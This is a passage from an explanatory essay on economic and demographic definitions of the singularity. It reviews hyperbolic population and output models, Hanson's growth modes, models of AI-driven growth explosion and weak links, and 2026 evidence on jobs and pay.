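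The turn had come much earlier, but it was visible only in the growth rate. To keep pace with the curve, the population had to grow by 1.7% a year in 1970, 2.1% in 1980, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at about 2.1% in the 1960s and then declined, so the population's lead over the curve shrank from roughly 13% in 1974 to 7% in 1987 and disappeared in the mid-1990s.

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The demographer Dean Spears explains in the same article that better food, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive. Families had not started having many more. Falling death rates can raise growth only once, because they cannot fall below zero. Parents tend to have fewer children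 when most survive, and education, city life and contraception also tend to lower birth rates. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts today's birth rate at slightly under half its 1960 level.

Human biology would have kept the population from following the curve even if parents had wanted larger families. From around the start of 2023, the curve required growth above 25% a year. Women between 15 and 49 make up about a quarter of the world's people, so each of them would have needed to have more than one baby a year.

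### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster said little about how a larger population speeds up its own growth. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer derived nearly the same equation from the claims that more people have more ideas and that better ideas let the land feed more people.

Sandberg gives the general form of the model. The derivation is easiest to follow when land and labour matter equally:

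1. Output Y depends on technology A and population L through Y = Y₀√(AL), where Y₀ is a constant. The square root reflects the fixed supply of land. If twice as many people work the same fields with the same tools, they grow only 41% more food.
2. Any surplus feeds more children, until output per person falls back to the subsistence level ȳ. Setting Y/L = ȳ gives L = (Y₀/ȳ)²A, so population is proportional to technology.
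3. Each person has the same chance of a useful idea, and each idea improves the existing technology by a certain percentage. Therefore A′ = BLA, where B measures inventiveness.
4. Since L is proportional to A, it grows at the same percentage rate, which is BL. Multiplying by L gives L′ = BL².

If land matters more or less than labour, B is multiplied by a constant, but the exponent is still 2, close to von Foerster's fitted value of 2.01.

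The third step is the most questionable. Good ideas may become harder to find, in which case technology might grow as A′ = BLA^θ with θ below 1. Since population is still proportional to technology, L′ is proportional to L^(1+θ). With θ = 0.5, for example, the exponent is 1.5 instead of 2. The population still becomes infinite at a finite date as long as θ is above zero.

Kremer first tested the model against population estimates going back a million years and found that growth rates had risen roughly in proportion to population until recent times. He then used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island off from the Old World and from each other. If people are the source of ideas, the regions that began with the most people should have advanced furthest by 1500, when European ships reconnected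 the world.

The regions ranked largely as the model predicted. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4, and Australia and Tasmania about 0.03 each. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years before. This is better evidence than another fitted curve, because the ranking could easily have contradicted the model. But five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. The Old World also had most of the plants and animals that are easy to domesticate, which could explain much of its lead over Australia even if the number of inventors had no effect.

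The model's prediction stopped working because it requires extra output to lead to extra people, and in the twentieth century richer families had fewer children. Kremer allowed for this by letting population growth first rise with income and then fall. "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled", a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that SSC Podcast (2019) released in audio, treats this change as the end of the old feedback loop.

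Technological progress could still have kept accelerating, because the population kept growing, though more slowly. The world had about 2.6 times as many people in 2020 as in 1960, so A′ = BLA implies technology should have advanced 2.6 times as fast. Economic growth has not sped up by anything like that much. Either ideas have become harder to find, or the number of people was never a good measure of the number of inventors. Sandberg describes a more hopeful reading by the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who thinks parents now invest more in fewer children, each of whom contributes more to technology.

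### Curves that swing faster and faster

Population followed a hyperbola only until the 1960s, but perhaps the only mistake was choosing 2026 as the critical date. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) fitted population from year 0 to 1998 and got a critical date of 2052, give or take ten years. They found similar dates for world output and stock market indices.

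Their curve has waves on top of the hyperbola:

N = A + (t_c − t)^z × [B + C cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + ψ)]

Because z is negative, N still becomes infinite at the critical date, t_c. The cosine makes growth swing above and below the trend. Because it depends on the logarithm of the remaining time, the swings get shorter as the date approaches. With their value of about 6 for ω, each crest is about 2.8 times closer to the critical date than the one before. If one crest came 1,000 years before the critical date, the next three would come about 357, 128 and 46 years before it. Physicists find the same pattern in materials about to break, and Sornette also looks for it before stock market crashes.

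Adding the waves cuts the typical error to about a quarter, but a curve with seven adjustable numbers should fit a short series well. The critical date moved little when Johansen and Sornette dropped the earliest or latest points, except when they ended the data in 1970. That exception is important because the slowdown begins then. Without the waves, the best-fitting critical date was 2078.

They also extrapolated the Dow Jones index of American shares, predicting that it would reach between 36,000 and 40,000 in 2018–2020. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. The forecast was three or four years early, which is not bad for a twenty-year forecast of share prices, but steady exponential growth would have given a similar answer. Growing at 6% a year from its level of 11,000 in 2000, the index would have reached 40,000 in 2022.

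Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since about 1970, but they argue that no real system reaches infinity. A spinning coin, for example, rattles faster and faster as it settles on a table, until friction suddenly stops it. Growth should likewise level off somewhat before the critical date, so they conclude that the slowdown shows humanity entering the transition to a new regime. The comparison is fair, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because both acceleration and its end would count as evidence for a coming singularity.

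### From population to output

World output continued to grow quickly after population growth slowed, so later researchers have paid more attention to output. The Russian historian Andrey Korotayev models population and technology together. In the version Sandberg gives, technology determines how many people the world can support, and it grows in proportion to population multiplied by the existing level of technology. If population stays near the supportable maximum, the result is again Kremer's hyperbola.

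*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), which belongs to the same line of work, fits world output from year 1 to 1973 with a steeper curve:

G = 17,355,487 / (2005.56 − t)²

G is output in billions of 1990 dollars. The square would be expected if population and output per person both followed hyperbolas, since total output is their product. With the data, von Foerster could have used this formula to predict an economic doomsday on Saturday, 23 July 2005.

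The curve matches recent output well. It gives $16.4 trillion for 1973, when actual output was about $16 trillion. But for year 1 it gives $4.3 billion, or about $14 per person per year for a population of 300 million. Angus Maddison, the economist whose estimates the study uses, took $400 as the bare minimum for survival. The good fit over two thousand years therefore comes mostly from the last hundred and fifty, when the numbers are largest and affect the calculation most.

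### Roodman's random histories

The most careful study of this kind is *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) by David Roodman, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Its data start in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people produced $400 each, or $1.6 billion in total, and end in 2019, when output was $73.6 trillion. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while early doublings must have taken thousands of years.

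Von Foerster had treated the ups and downs of history as errors around a smooth curve, but Roodman made them part of the growth process. In his model, output tends to grow at a rate that depends on its size, but random shocks such as the Black Death push it up or down, and each shock affects all later output. He estimated from the data whether growth accelerates, and by how much. He hoped this would make infinite output merely possible instead of inevitable.

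Roodman ran the fitted model 10,000 times from 10,000 BCE. Some simulated histories exploded by 3000 BCE and others had not done so by 5000 CE, and the median explosion year was 1527. When he started the model from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance of no explosion at all was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

This tiny probability deserves little weight because it allows for random shocks and errors in estimating the model's parameters but not, as Roodman points out, for the possibility that the model itself is wrong. Even a 10% chance that growth no longer follows his equation would matter far more than the 1 in 10⁶⁹.

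He also checked whether the model could have predicted each data point from the earlier ones. If the model were correct, each actual value would be equally likely to fall at any percentile of the predicted range. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the chance of three such values in a row somewhere among his fourteen tests is only about 1%. All four values since 1990 were low in their predicted ranges. The Industrial Revolution was too abrupt, and recent growth has been too slow and steady, to fit a single smooth law.

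| Fit | Data | Exponent φ | Infinite in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | Population, year 0 to 1958 | 2.01 | 2026 ± 5.5 years |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population, year 0 to 1998 | About 1.7 | 2052 ± 10 years |
| *A Compact Mathematical Model* | Output, year 1 to 1973 | 1.5 | 2005 |
| Roodman | Output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | About 1.6 | 2047 ± 16 years |

Two of the four dates have passed. Both came from data that ended before growth slowed, while the two later dates come from data that include at least part of the slowdown. As with Modis's S-curve, the forecast changes when new data are added.

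Like Sandberg, Roodman treats the infinity as a limit of the model. He suggests that one thing the model may leave out is the time new inventions take to spread. Including this delay rules out infinity, as delays do in Solomonoff's model. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) describes people inventing new things by combining old ones, and hyperbolic growth in its model also stays finite when the process advances in steps.

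The other candidate is the natural environment. When Roodman adds resources that economic activity uses up, his simulated economy takes off and then collapses. The political scientist Rein Taagepera, whose 1979 model Sandberg describes, had also found that hyperbolic growth can end in depletion and decline, depending on whether societies learn to recycle in time. Roodman's main conclusion is that long-run growth is unstable and could end in an explosion or a crash. He considers AI the most plausible cause of any further explosion.

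### Hanson's growth modes

Roodman's difficulty with the Industrial Revolution suggests a different description of economic history, which Hanson had proposed in 2000. Hanson divides it into three growth modes. In each mode, output doubles at a steady rate until a new way of life brings a much faster one.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
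| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Growth within each mode is exponential, so none of these curves has a finite-time singularity. Hanson uses "singularity" to mean the jump from one mode to the next, and by that definition two have already happened. A third jump as large as the earlier ones would divide the 6.3-year doubling time by between 144 and 246, reducing it to roughly 9 to 16 days, and the world economy would grow more in a year than it has since the Stone Age.

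Hanson also noticed that output had grown a few hundredfold during each completed mode before the next began. On Roodman's figures, output has grown about a hundredfold since 1820. If output kept doubling every 19 years, it would reach 200 times the 1820 level in about 2038 and 500 times in about 2063. Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly" suggests a new mode within the next century.

The doubling time of 6.3 years comes from Hanson's fitted curve. It implies growth of nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never sustained. With the 19-year doubling time from 2000 to 2019 instead, the last speed-up was only about 48-fold, and the next doubling time would be between four weeks and five months. That would still be an extraordinary change, but the famous estimate of a week or two depends on the 6.3-year figure.

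A more basic problem is that three modes provide only two speed-ups. If the size of a speed-up varies randomly around a typical value, and 246 and 144 are two draws, the standard statistical formula gives a 95% range for the next one of about half to nearly 70,000. Applied to the doubling time of 6.3 years, that range puts the next doubling time between 50 minutes and 12 years, so it includes a slowdown. The pattern also doesn't guarantee a fourth mode. Someone who had seen only the change from hunting to farming would have had no other speed-up to compare it with.

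Hanson's account nevertheless fits some facts better than a single hyperbola does. Johansen and Sornette report that population took more than 1,600 years after year 0 to double from 300 million to 600 million. Von Foerster's curve predicts about 1,000 years. Separate modes would produce the observed pattern of steady, slow growth followed by a sharp rise after 1800. However, a new mode can always explain a change of pace after it has happened, and the theory gives no cause that would let anyone predict the next mode.

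Johansen and Sornette took their series of world output from Hanson, who had drawn mainly on estimates by the economist Bradford DeLong. Hanson saw a sequence of exponentials in the data, while Johansen and Sornette saw a hyperbola that becomes infinite around 2052. These descriptions imply very different futures, but the available data on the past could not show which was right.

### How good are the ancient numbers?

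Historians have to estimate most early populations from settlements, farmland and scattered records, although Rome and China held censuses. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled one of the most widely used collections of estimates, admitted that their early figures were hypothetical. Roodman quotes them as saying that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky", or at least "not often".

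Estimates in a US Census Bureau collection range from 1 to 10 million people for 10,000 BCE and from 170 to 400 million for year 1. Depending on the figures chosen, the population doubled anywhere from every 1,200 to every 2,400 years between those dates. Even the faster pace is far slower than any in the last two centuries, so growth has clearly accelerated greatly. But such wide ranges make it very difficult to tell whether growth rose gradually throughout those ten thousand years or jumped when farming began.

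Von Foerster's curve gives a population of 95 million for year 1, which is below every estimate in the Census Bureau's range. He reported that the curve matched population estimates to within 7%, but that result depended on the estimates available to him in 1960.

A more awkward problem, which Johansen and Sornette mention, is that scholars have used statistical models to fill in population figures for past centuries. If a historian draws a smooth curve between two uncertain dates and a physicist later fits an equation to points on it, the equation will partly reflect the historian's curve. This would especially affect small waves around the trend, such as the ones Johansen and Sornette report.

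Estimates of early output add little evidence beyond the population estimates. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so economists estimate output before then largely by multiplying population by a nearly constant income. A hyperbola in ancient output therefore mostly reflects the population estimates. The two series diverge only in the last two centuries, when the data are much better. In that period, population stopped growing hyperbolically, while output grew faster than Roodman's model predicts in the nineteenth century and more slowly in recent decades.

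## Could AI make economic growth explode, or end the need for human work?

Kremer's feedback loop between people and ideas broke in the twentieth century, when rising incomes stopped leading to larger families. AI could restore it, because if computers can do people's jobs, a company that wants more workers can buy more computers, and extra output again leads to extra labour. One economic definition of the singularity concerns how this would affect growth, and another concerns how it would affect people.

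The first definition of the singularity is a growth explosion, in which the economic growth rate rises without limit. The writer Calum Chace proposed the second in his 2016 book *The Economic Singularity*: the point at which machines do most jobs so well and so cheaply that most people can no longer earn a living by working. He treats this point as separate from the arrival of superintelligence and expects it to come first.

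Growth could explode while everyone still has well-paid work. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist Nordhaus (2017) simulated an economy with a constant number of workers, where machines improve by 10% a year and replace labour fairly easily. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about seventy years, and by year 80 wages are rising by 200% a year. Labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, but total income grows so fast that the shrinking share is worth more every year. In his model, if output per worker rises a thousandfold, labour's share falls to a quarter of what it was and wages still rise 250-fold.

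People could also lose their livelihoods without growth exploding. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, point out that a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. If a robot that costs $29,000 a year replaces someone paid $30,000, the employer saves $1,000 a year while the worker loses the full salary. Nordhaus mentions a model by Jeffrey Sachs, Seth Benzell and Guillermo LaGarda in which robots can make young workers and later generations poorer, even though growth never explodes.

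### Workers that can be copied

In ordinary economies, growth through investment slows down because machines accumulate faster than people. Suppose a third of all income goes to the owners of machines and buildings, and the rest to workers. Doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 26%, but it doubles the cost of wear and tear. After enough doublings, repairs use up everything people save, and accumulation stops. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, investors can double the labor along with the machines, so output doubles too and accumulation can go on indefinitely.

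This alone would not make growth fast. Suppose people invest 20% of output, the capital stock is worth two and a half years of output, and 5% of it wears out each year. Investment adds 8% to the stock and wear removes 5%, so the economy grows by 3% a year. This growth needs no new ideas, but 3% is an ordinary rate. For faster growth, the machines must also keep getting better or cheaper.

*Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998) links faster growth to the replacement of human workers by assuming that computers able to replace people fall in price as quickly as computers usually do. Hanson found that growth could easily become ten times as fast or more. With the cautious numbers in a later version, output grows by 4.3% a year before machines take over most jobs and by roughly 40% afterwards, so it doubles about every two years instead of every sixteen. Because growth then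 stays near the new rate, this is a jump to a new growth mode, in the terms of Hanson's history of the economy, and not an explosion in the strict sense.

In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages first rise and then fall. Computers start with the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. As they get cheaper, they make the remaining human work more valuable, as a better spreadsheet helps an accountant. Later they take most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices, because no employer will pay a person more than an equally good machine costs. If that machine costs $100,000 a year and its price halves every two years, the most a person can earn for the same work falls to about $3,100 a year after ten years and $98 after twenty.

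Economists often reply that people will always find work because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, since an hour of her time is worth more in court. The argument is correct, but it doesn't determine how much he earns, and it depends on there being only one of her. If the lawyer could run copies of herself for five dollars an hour, a copy would do the typing unless the secretary accepted less than that.

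Hanson announced the model on a mailing list, where a reader named Joe Jenkins asked whether an intelligent machine would tolerate thousands of copies of itself. Jenkins conceded that one willing machine would be enough. He also asked whether the result required the machines to be slaves, and Hanson answered that it didn't matter. Machines that owned themselves would still compete with each other, and with people, for the same jobs. If they were counted as part of the population, their numbers would also grow faster than output, so average consumption would fall even though the economy was growing enormously.

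Full automation would not necessarily lower wages. In a survey of models of full automation, Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would consistently raise growth and shrink labour's share of income. Faster growth pushes wages up while the shrinking share pushes them down, so wages could rise or fall. The outcome depends on factors such as how scarce natural resources are and which kinds of technology improve. If people owned enough of the machines, their incomes could hold up even if wages collapsed, but they would no longer earn their living by working.

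### Two kinds of explosion

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite within a finite time, which is called a finite-time singularity.

Fully automating the production of goods is enough for Type I, provided that technology keeps improving. If the productivity of machines also rises by 3% a year in the economy above, which grew by 3% a year, output grows by 6% at first. Better machines then produce more output to invest in more machines, so annual growth reaches 15% after 25 years, 34% after 50 and 159% after 100. This is the same double exponential as in Kurzweil's model of computing.

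A Type II explosion needs a second loop, in which machines produce the knowledge that improves machines. In one model that Sandberg describes, the population is constant and knowledge grows in proportion to K^β × A^θ, where K is capital, A is existing knowledge, and β and θ measure how much each contributes to new discoveries. Output becomes infinite at a finite date if β + θ is above 1. Values of 0.5 and 0.6 would be enough together, though neither could produce an explosion alone.

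The model multiplies its inputs together, so enough extra computers can always make up for a shortage of researchers. Whether the real economy works this way is the main question in the economics of the singularity, and it applies to AI research as well as to factories. Trammell and Korinek note that automating research may not transform the economy by itself. Most of the economy could therefore keep growing at its usual pace even if AI progress showed the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues test for.

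### Nordhaus's six tests

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. If the price of machines falls by 1% relative to wages and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. When it is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their budget on machines as these get cheaper. The fastest-improving part of the economy then becomes the largest, and growth speeds up. When the elasticity is below 1, the share spent on machines shrinks, and human labour, which changes slowly, determines how fast the economy grows.

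Nordhaus defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. He derived six signs that should appear as one approaches and looked for them in American data, mostly up to about 2015.

| Expected sign | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and hard to distinguish from it | Ambiguous |
| Faster productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and only 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
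| Rising share of income for capital | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Capital falling slowly relative to output since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information technology in all capital | Rising, but more than a century away from dominance | Positive |
| Hidden gains from technology showing up in other industries | No broad rise in their productivity through 2014 | Negative |

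The last test addresses a common objection from Silicon Valley that official statistics miss the benefits of new technology. If computers were improving far more than the figures showed, the industries that use them should have become visibly more productive.

He also checked whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest, which would speed up growth somewhat. American spending since 1929 has shifted slightly the other way, slowing growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a shift toward those goods could not have made growth explode, because total growth would only have approached the rate of the fastest-improving goods.

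Some figures released since Nordhaus published the final version in 2021 look more favourable to a singularity. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports official data showing that output per hour in American businesses outside farming has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. This only brings growth back to roughly its average since 1947. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947.

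Spending on information technology has also surged. According to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026), data centre construction reached an annual pace of $105 billion in October 2026, nearly double the year before. That is about a third of 1% of American output, excluding the chips inside the buildings. But the elasticity may be lower than Nordhaus thought. Jones and Tonetti cite Young's 2025 estimate of only 0.4 to 0.5.

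Business output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% in the third quarter of 2026, less than a fifth of Nordhaus's 20% threshold, so his verdict that the singularity is not near still fits the data. In his simulation, growth passes that threshold when capital receives 80% of all income. He extends the trend in capital's share in a straight line and gets a date around 2100. Starting again from the 2026 share gives the 2090s. These dates are less convincing than his verdict, because a singularity would by definition make capital's share rise faster than the straight line implies.

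The 80% mark would also be a very late warning sign. In a model with Nordhaus's elasticity of 1.25, labour's share falls from 53% to 20% only after output per worker has risen about 130-fold, and growth that large would be obvious much earlier. The elasticity itself is better to watch, although past estimates may not be a good guide to it. Nordhaus remarks that going from two pilots to one doubles labour productivity, while going from one to none raises it infinitely, and historical data consist almost entirely of changes of the first kind.

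### When nine tasks out of ten are free

In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in the cold. Kremer later used the accident to illustrate how one weak part can ruin an otherwise excellent product. Jones and Tonetti apply this idea to AI, using "weak link" to mean a task that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits total output.

In the simplest case, all tasks are equally important, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and workers stay at their old tasks. If machines can then do a share s of the tasks in unlimited amounts and at no cost, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). It doubles when machines do half of the tasks this way, and rises tenfold when they do nine tenths. Similarly, a traveller who can instantly cross nine of a journey's ten equal stretches arrives in a tenth of the time. No AI could actually do tasks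 in unlimited amounts at no cost.

Output rises much more if workers can move between tasks. When nine tasks out of ten become free, nine tenths of the workers have nothing to do. If they can all join the tenth task, ten times as many people work on it, and output rises by another factor of ten. With an elasticity of 0.5, the multiplier becomes 1/(1 − s)². Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which means the least productive tasks limit output even more.

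| Share of tasks made free | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| One third | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| Half | 2 | 4 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| Nine tenths | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |
| All | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

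Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so even infinite free software would make the country only about 2% richer. The second row roughly corresponds to all work that people do at a computer, if that work accounts for half of what the economy pays to labour. Jones and Tonetti use the version in which workers stay, and get a gain of slightly under 20% from automating all of it. That figure is probably too low for the long run, since it leaves millions of former office workers idle forever. The version in which everyone moves is too high, because an accountant can't become an electrician overnight, and more workers can't remove some weak links, such as a shortage of land.

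The example also shows that an economy can meet one of the two economic definitions without meeting the other. The tenth task, the weak link that only people can supply, holds back growth but also keeps wages up, because the other nine tasks are free and all income goes to the people who do the tenth. If everyone can join them, everyone's wage rises a hundredfold. If nobody can, one worker in ten earns a hundred times as much as before and the other nine have no paid work. This second case fits Chace's definition of the singularity, although the economy has grown tenfold and then stopped.

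Everything then depends on the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities:

- *Some tasks always need people.* They suggest comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old house or running a kindergarten class. Output rises a lot as the other tasks become free, but in the end growth slows to the rate at which people themselves get better at the remaining work, which they put at 0.5% a year.
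- *Machines eventually do everything.* Labour stops being a limit, and growth explodes.
- *The human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.* Growth may or may not explode, depending on how quickly ideas improve the machines.

### Can weak links and explosive growth both be right?

The case for weak links draws heavily on history. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an essay by Charles Jones (of Jones and Tonetti). American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electric light, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth did not speed up. In the abstract of the essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will accelerate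 only when AI has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

This history is a less certain guide to the effects of a technology that could do nearly every task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the productivity growth of American business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. Past automation was thus very powerful, but it always left plenty of weak links.

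In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then both at the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the opposite case, that AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or around 30% a year. Their main argument is that digital workers can be copied, so their number could grow far faster than any human population. They considered nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They judged explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but warned against high confidence.

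One of their arguments partly reconciles the two sides. Weak links limit how high output can rise, but not how fast it reaches that limit. Suppose AI makes nine tenths of all tasks free over twenty years. With an elasticity of 0.5, output grows by 12% a year if workers stay in their current tasks and by 26% if they move to the remaining ones. With an elasticity of 0.3, the rates are 5% and 18%. Growth stops accelerating when the easy tasks run out, so there is no explosion in the strict sense, but two decades at 18% would make the economy 27 times as large. The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about how many tasks machines will take over, and how quickly.

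The forecasts differ accordingly. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu assumes AI will profitably take over only about 5% of tasks within ten years. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel criticised some of his data choices and estimated a larger effect. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, published its estimate in September 2025. Jones and Tonetti simulate one future in which automation with AI follows its past pattern and another in which machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones, expecting automation to come much earlier.

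| Forecast | Predicted effect |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Less than 0.1 percentage points added to yearly productivity growth for ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.7 points added |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | Output 1.5% higher in 2035 |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern | Yearly growth of 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pattern | Yearly growth of nearly 10% by 2040, and infinite income before 2060 unless some tasks stay human |
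| Bayesian Investor | Yearly growth of at least 30% by 2040 |

Jones and Tonetti's model can produce either a singularity or a century without explosive growth. If the fast version followed the simple equation X′ = gX^φ, the exponent would be about 2.06 and income would become infinite after 23 years. In the full simulation, weak links delay this to about forty years after the 2020 start. The slow version has an exponent of 0.95, so income never becomes infinite, though growth climbs very gradually towards 19% a year. The threshold for an explosion is an exponent of 1, so a small error in the data could move the slow version across it.

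The data are also rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over since 1920, a measurement they call "heroic". In the slow scenario, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that advantage almost vanishes. They describe the numbers as preliminary, and the numbers have since changed. In the fastest scenario, growth in 2040 was just under 10% in the March version of the paper and 13% in the version Bayesian Investor read in July.

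The fast version is already clearly wrong on one point. It starts with growth of 4.2% a year in 2020, about double the actual rate. The economy as a whole has plainly not begun to behave like the computer industry, though growth could still accelerate later.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. That seems right, and the disagreement is hard to settle by looking at growth so far. The low forecasts are more believable for the next several years, because firms change slowly and most tasks still need people. They are much weaker evidence about an economy where machines can do almost everything, which Acemoglu's estimate, for instance, does not cover.

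### What has happened to jobs and pay?

Mass unemployability should be easier to see than the early stages of a growth explosion, and American figures for late 2026 show no sign of it. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports a loss of 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Yet the unemployment rate was 4%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and there were 1.09 vacancies for every unemployed person. Employers had added an average of 86,000 jobs a month from January to October, compared with fewer than 10,000 a month in 2025. The AI boom created some of those jobs, in data centre construction.

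Young people are the exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month in the records of ADP, a large payroll company. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others.

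Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%. Firms mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or growing where they use it to help with a task. Beginners may be more affected because AI is good at textbook knowledge, which is most of what a graduate brings to a first job, and worse at what people learn through years of practice.

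Critics offered explanations other than AI for the gap as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. But the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after rates had peaked. It also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer jobs. A brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) mentions other studies from the United States and Britain that found similar effects on the hiring of young people.

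*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* also lists evidence that AI's effect may be smaller than the gap suggests. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT. National surveys also show a smaller gap than the payroll records, which include few small firms. AI is probably responsible for part of the gap, but nobody has established how much. Even if AI caused all of it, the gap affects one age group in some occupations, which is far from most people being unable to earn a living.

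Pay is growing slowly. RTTNews' *U.S. Employment Unexpectedly Dips By 6,000 Jobs In November* (2026) reports that average hourly earnings rose by 3.0% over the year. After inflation, hourly compensation in American business rose by 1.0% in the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose by 2.1%. Workers received about half of the gain in productivity, which is why labour's share of output keeps falling. In Hanson's model, wages rise while machines mainly complement people and fall once machines mainly replace them. Real pay is still rising, so on average machines do not yet mainly replace people.

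The unemployment rate would be a poor way to detect Chace's singularity, because it counts only people who are looking for work. It fell in November largely because the workforce shrank by 178,000. Retirements and tighter immigration enforcement explain much of the shrinkage this year, but the rate would also fall if people gave up looking for jobs. A better measure is the share of 25- to 54-year-olds who have a job, which was about 80% in 2025, close to its highest level in two decades. If that share fell year after year while output kept growing strongly, it would be hard to explain the decline by anything other than machines doing the work.

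## Is it a change in how society is organised?

Some writers define the singularity as a break in social institutions, whatever causes it. For example, if most people could no longer earn a living, wages could not remain the main way of distributing income, and taxes, pensions and schools would have to change too. In *The Technological Singularity* (2015), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan writes that a singularity would occur if exponential technological progress ended human affairs as we understand them. The economy, government, the law and the state "would not survive in their present form". Other values would replace today's basic ones, and people would have to rethink what it means to be an individual or to be alive.

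This definition is close to Ulam's sentence about the mode of human life, but it lists things one could check. The words "present form" make it too broad. In 1750 slavery was legal in every European overseas empire, and serfdom bound peasants to the land in much of eastern Europe. By 1950 both were illegal almost everywhere, and income tax, state pensions and the limited company had become ordinary in rich countries. Shanahan presumably means something faster and deeper, but his definition sets no speed or minimum size, so it doesn't exclude the changes of those two centuries.

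### Cells that became animals

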